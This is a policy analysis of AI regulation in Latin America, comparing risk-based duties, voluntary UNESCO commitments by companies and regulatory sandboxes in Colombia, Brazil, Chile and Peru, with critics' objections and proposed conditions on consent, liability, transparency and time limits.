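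According to CGI.br's analysis of the Brazilian bill, risk-based regulation moves some of the work from the state to companies, because each company has to assess and manage the risks of its own products. In principle, that suits a country with few inspectors. But it works only if the assessment is compulsory, which is why CGI.br finds the optional version in Article 12 contradictory and wants to change it. CGI.br also points out that the assessment can be simple. A developer compares its product with the lists in the law at one stage of the work, perhaps using a template from the regulator. A full algorithmic impact assessment takes much more work.

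Legislators can also scale the duties to the size of the company. Brazil's bill directs regulators to set different criteria for small firms and start-ups that develop the national technology industry, and simpler rules for some research and public-interest projects. Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts lighter treatment for small firms during preliminary assessment but opposes it for high-risk products that reach the market, because large groups could let small companies develop risky systems under the lighter rules and then buy them. A rejected loan applicant suffers the same harm whether the software came from a start-up or a multinational. Simplifying the forms and extending the deadlines for small firms makes more sense than excusing them from testing for discrimination.

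Phasing is the other reply, but people use the word in two senses. Peru has a law in force and introduces its duties in stages, so that companies know what is coming and the regulator has dates to prepare for. The five authors mean building capacity before legislating. This avoids passing a law that goes unenforced, but it removes the pressure of a deadline, and finance ministries rarely pay for inspectors to enforce a law that doesn't exist. It would also suit companies that want to postpone rules indefinitely, a strategy Leitão attributes to companies in Brazil. Nothing in the paper suggests that the five authors intend such a delay.

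Institutions also vary as much within a country as between countries. Banks already answer to financial supervisors, who are used to examining how lenders measure risk and are usually among the better-staffed public bodies. Brazil's decision to rely on sector regulators makes use of that experience and staffing. Credit scoring is therefore one of the easier high-risk uses to supervise, so it is hard to justify leaving it off the Senate's list because of weak capacity. Hiring software is harder to supervise because employers in every industry use it and no single regulator knows them all.

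It is too early to tell from national experience whether European-style duties are too heavy for the region. Brazil and Chile have not enacted theirs, Peru's are less than a year old, and El Salvador's law doesn't include them. Experience so far does support a narrower approach than copying the AI Act, without waiting for strong institutions. A law could list a few high-risk uses and require a simple assessment of each, starting where a competent regulator already exists and setting fixed dates for the rest. That would fit the five authors' call to prioritise according to capacity.

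## How to protect people without stifling local innovation

Melguizo wants governments to regulate AI and invest in it together, but he has not said which instruments would let them do both. He has made no known statement on regulatory sandboxes. He supported Brazil's bill in his own name in 2022, while the paper he co-signed in 2025 advises building capacity before making rules. The instrument he has worked on most closely is voluntary company commitments, for UNESCO, but he hasn't said whether he thinks they are enough.

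Melguizo's remarks in Montevideo in October 2024 suggest what kind of local innovation he values. He named five digital hubs that he ranked in the world's top 10%, according to Public: São Paulo in financial technology, Mexico City in commerce, Bogotá in mobility, Santiago in insurance and Buenos Aires in agribusiness. AI rules would affect these hubs unevenly, which is another argument for a short list of high-risk uses. For example, a duty to test credit-scoring software for discrimination would fall on lenders in São Paulo but barely affect a company in Buenos Aires that predicts crop yields.

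### What companies have promised UNESCO

In February 2024 eight organisations signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply its Recommendation. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) lists them as Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, INNIT and the GSMA, which represents mobile operators. They agreed to guarantee human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell and use AI. According to CGTN (2024), they must also look for harmful effects and prevent, reduce or remedy them in line with domestic law. UNESCO reports that the agreement treats testing before release as essential and calls for further risk assessments once a product is in use.

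UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, whose strategy Melguizo led, brings companies together to promote the Recommendation. Members' tasks are fairly light. UNESCO listed Salesforce's first priorities on joining as "industry thought leadership", sharing good practice and supporting UNESCO's ethical impact assessment. In *Unlocking the power of ethical AI in sustainable development*, the GSMA says it agreed to help train policymakers and companies in Latin America. The eight signatories also committed to contributing to "smart regional regulations", according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo, among eight tech firms adopting UNESCO’s AI ethics framework*. Companies know things about their products that legislators need to hear, but they also have an interest in light rules.

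The programme in CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Melguizo as moderator of the council's panel at the Montevideo summit, with speakers from Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce, the GSMA and Lenovo. That doesn't mean he agreed with what they said. Public's release quotes an unnamed speaker welcoming the private sector's commitment.

The panel mostly discussed skills. Members called for coordinated training and offered tools they already had, including Salesforce's free online courses, the GSMA's training for governments and companies, and an AI-based employment map from Telefónica's foundation. These could help with the skills gap that Melguizo raised at the same event, but they wouldn't help someone find out why a bank's software rejected their loan application.

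The one real advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. A multinational can change how it tests its products in every country at once, including countries with no AI law and no prospect of one. But nobody outside the company has to check that it did. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation, objects that governments and companies can adopt or ignore such commitments, and that no independent international institution has the authority to assess compliance. The reference to domestic legislation is another weakness. If a country's law gives the rejected applicant no remedy, a company could argue that it has kept its promise without offering one. The applicant's bank, or the start-up that sold it the software, may not have signed any commitment.

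Chile's experience suggests that companies respond better when a public authority gives the instructions. In 2022 its consumer agency told businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with a chatbot or paying prices that change with demand, and prohibited manipulative design. Gutiérrez and Hurtado report that retailers resisted at first, but that Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile has since observed wide compliance. This is one expert's impression rather than a measurement. The agency was interpreting existing consumer law, so it didn't have to wait for a general AI law.

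Chile also found problems by requiring the state to be more open. Its transparency council surveyed the algorithms that public bodies used and found that some allocated social benefits without people knowing or being able to complain. The survey led to ways for people to appeal and ask for explanations, which cost start-ups nothing. Allocating benefits was one of the uses of AI that Melguizo mentioned in 2022.

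Peru's regulation has the force of law but is partly voluntary for companies. Public bodies must analyse the impact of high-risk systems, while private firms may choose whether to do so. The lead agency can't inspect or fine those firms. A bank in Lima, for example, doesn't have to assess in advance how its software might harm loan applicants.

### How a sandbox works

The term "sandbox" comes from computing, where it means an isolated space for running programs that might be dangerous. Financial regulators borrowed it for supervised trials of new products, and data protection authorities later adopted it for AI.

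A regulator first decides who may apply to a sandbox. Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection law, opened its sandbox to Colombian and foreign companies and to public bodies. Their projects had to use AI in e-commerce, advertising or marketing and still be at the design stage, according to SIC Colombia's *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in AI projects* (2021).

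The regulator and the participant then agree on terms, including whether to relax any rules. *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025), a study for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, compares Colombia's two approaches. The SIC exempts nobody from data protection law and gives participants free, non-binding advice on how to comply. A national decree issued in December 2021 lets other regulators spare participants some of the normal consequences of regulation while they test a product, but those regulators can't relax fundamental rights or substantive labour and tax obligations.

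During the trial, the participant learns where its product may break the law, and the regulator learns where the law is unclear. In 2023 Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, proposed a sandbox to find out how the transparency rules for automated decisions in Article 20 of the country's data protection law should apply to generative AI, whose outputs are hard to explain.

When the trial ends, the participant returns to the ordinary rules and the regulator should report what it has learned. Norway's data protection authority produces an exit report on each project. France's authority publishes a summary of its work and recommendations, which companies that did not take part can also use.

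Víctor Muñoz, Melguizo's business partner, strongly supports this approach. Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, describes sandboxes as laboratories where companies, public bodies and regulators work together, so that governments can collect evidence for better rules while protecting consumers. He wants countries to use sandboxes to develop institutions, technical skills and supervision before adopting complex regulation, and he also asks for stronger accountability.

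Muñoz's argument for learning first is reasonable, but he offers no results from any sandbox, and his source for how they work is his own 2020 column. He was also a senior official in Colombia's presidency in 2021, when a presidential office co-wrote the rules of the SIC's scheme. At one point the article confuses the AI Act's high-risk uses with banned ones, which makes the European alternative look harsher than it is.

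### Three projects in Colombia

Colombia's scheme was the only AI sandbox that Camacho Gutiérrez found operating in Latin America when her research ended in December 2023. It accepted two projects in 2021. The company NaaS Colombia wanted to use AI to build a new model for digital microcredit, and the city of Barranquilla was designing a chatbot to answer residents and promote its events. In 2022 the SIC accepted one more project, a tool from Wolman Group to prevent online impersonation. Camacho Gutiérrez found no record of projects in 2023 and concluded that the authority had apparently abandoned the scheme.

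The SIC had not published any results or lessons. A report on the microcredit project would have been especially useful, because other lenders could have learned from it how to design a credit model that respects people's data. Without published results, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the advice changed any of the three products or whether they reached the market.

Even so, the official documents proposing sandboxes in Brazil and Chile cite Colombia as a success. CAF helped with the design in all three countries. Latin American governments were not simply copying the EU, at least on sandboxes. Camacho Gutiérrez traces much of the region's interest in them to CAF and the OECD, and notes that it began well before the EU published its first draft of the AI Act.

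Peru has also provided for a sandbox in its 2025 regulation but had not developed it by August 2026, according to Gutiérrez and Hurtado.

Three projects in two years show that a sandbox can't be a country's main protection against harmful AI, because almost every company will be outside it. But three projects are too few to show that sandboxes fail.

### What the critics object to

Camacho Gutiérrez questions the assumption behind sandboxes that regulation hinders innovation, though she doesn't reject sandboxes themselves. She argues that once governments accept this assumption, they stop comparing sandboxes with other tools, such as impact assessments, audits and duties of care. None of the Latin American proposals she studied explains why a sandbox would work better than these tools.

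She also sees a problem at each stage of a trial. Regulators choose participants using definitions of innovation so broad that they exclude almost nothing, and the schemes give no special consideration to small or medium-sized firms. Large companies with lawyers and spare staff may benefit most, which is a serious flaw in a policy meant to help local innovators. Participants may also gain an advantage over competitors who have to follow the normal rules without help. A regulator that has advised a company on its product may later find it hard to investigate that company impartially. Customers may also mistake participation for official approval.

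A regulator that only gives advice could probably do so under its ordinary powers, without a regulatory sandbox, while one that relaxes rules may attract more companies but increase the risk to the public. The Government of Brazil's *Guía de referencia del sandbox regulatorio* says that experiments can produce evidence for better decisions without endangering the safety standards the state requires. That is possible when the relaxed rule only requires a form or a fee, but less convincing when the rule exists to prevent harm.

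TEDIC's objection that people become test subjects without clear guarantees is stronger for some trials than for others. Colombia's scheme accepted only projects that had not yet begun to process personal data, so any risk to people would come later. But if a lender used experimental software to decide real loan applications, the applicants would be test subjects exactly as TEDIC describes.

TEDIC also asks whether sandboxes regulate AI in the public interest or merely speed up its use "under a veneer of regulatory legitimacy". The question matters most where trials come before any AI law, as Paraguay's ministry proposed, because a ministry can delay the law indefinitely by asking for more tests.

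Access Now, an international digital rights group, goes further and rejects balancing rights against innovation at all. Giandana Gigena, in *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, argues that the mere possibility of violating fundamental rights is reason enough not to deploy a system. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any automated credit decision, and many human ones. Yet he supports sandboxes under an independent data protection authority, partly because they can help small firms reach the market sooner. In practice, he therefore disagrees with someone like Muñoz less than his principles suggest, and mostly about the conditions.

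### Conditions that would answer the critics

Four conditions would address most of these objections: participants' customers give informed consent, someone is liable for harm, the regulator publishes results, and the trial has an end date. Existing schemes and bills meet only some of these conditions. The table compares them on the last three, using Camacho Gutiérrez's findings up to May 2024.

| Scheme | Liability for harm to others | Time limit | Results |
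|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's data protection sandbox | Set in agreements the public can't see | Two completed rounds | None published |
| Colombia's 2021 decree | Participants are liable | Temporary by definition | No indicators of success |
| Brazil's data protection proposal | Left open in the consultation | Limited period | Guidelines and indicators planned |
| Chile's AI bill | Participants are liable | Limited period under an agreed plan | No indicators of success |

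Consent is the condition governments have neglected most. Camacho Gutiérrez cites research finding that sandbox trials usually go ahead without the consent of the people who use the product. In a lending trial, the bank should tell applicants that the software is experimental and let them have a person decide instead, without reducing their chance of getting the loan. Otherwise, applicants who urgently need money have no real choice.

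Chile's bill handles liability sensibly. Participants have to pay for damage they cause, but avoid administrative fines if they follow the regulator's instructions in good faith. This reduces a start-up's legal risk without passing the cost to its customers. The original version of Brazil's AI bill also kept participants liable to third parties. Chile's bill is unlikely to pass, since President José Antonio Kast's government has announced a replacement text.

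Giandana Gigena wants stricter terms, with developers liable even when they are not at fault and, preferably, insured before they deploy a system. That would protect the public well, but the cost of insurance could keep out the small local firms that sandboxes are supposed to help. A government that wants those firms to take part could pay their premiums during the trial. Camacho Gutiérrez recommends requiring foreign companies to accept local jurisdiction explicitly, for example by appointing a representative in the country.

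Brazil's proposal is the best on transparency. ANPD planned to measure participants' performance, publish what it learned and take advice from a committee that includes academics, industry and civil society. Colombia's decree requires a public consultation of at least 15 days on each proposed sandbox. Giandana Gigena would also publish every application, including rejected ones, so outsiders could see whether the regulator favoured anyone.

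Even if each trial has an end date, a government can still postpone legislation, so the law needs a date too. In *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial*, Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda (2026) propose that Colombia combine sandboxes with periodic reviews of its legislation and independent technical audits. Legislators could then correct a law as evidence comes in. Regulators can also start with existing rules, as ANPD proposed to do with Article 20, so that people keep their current rights while the state works out what else they need.
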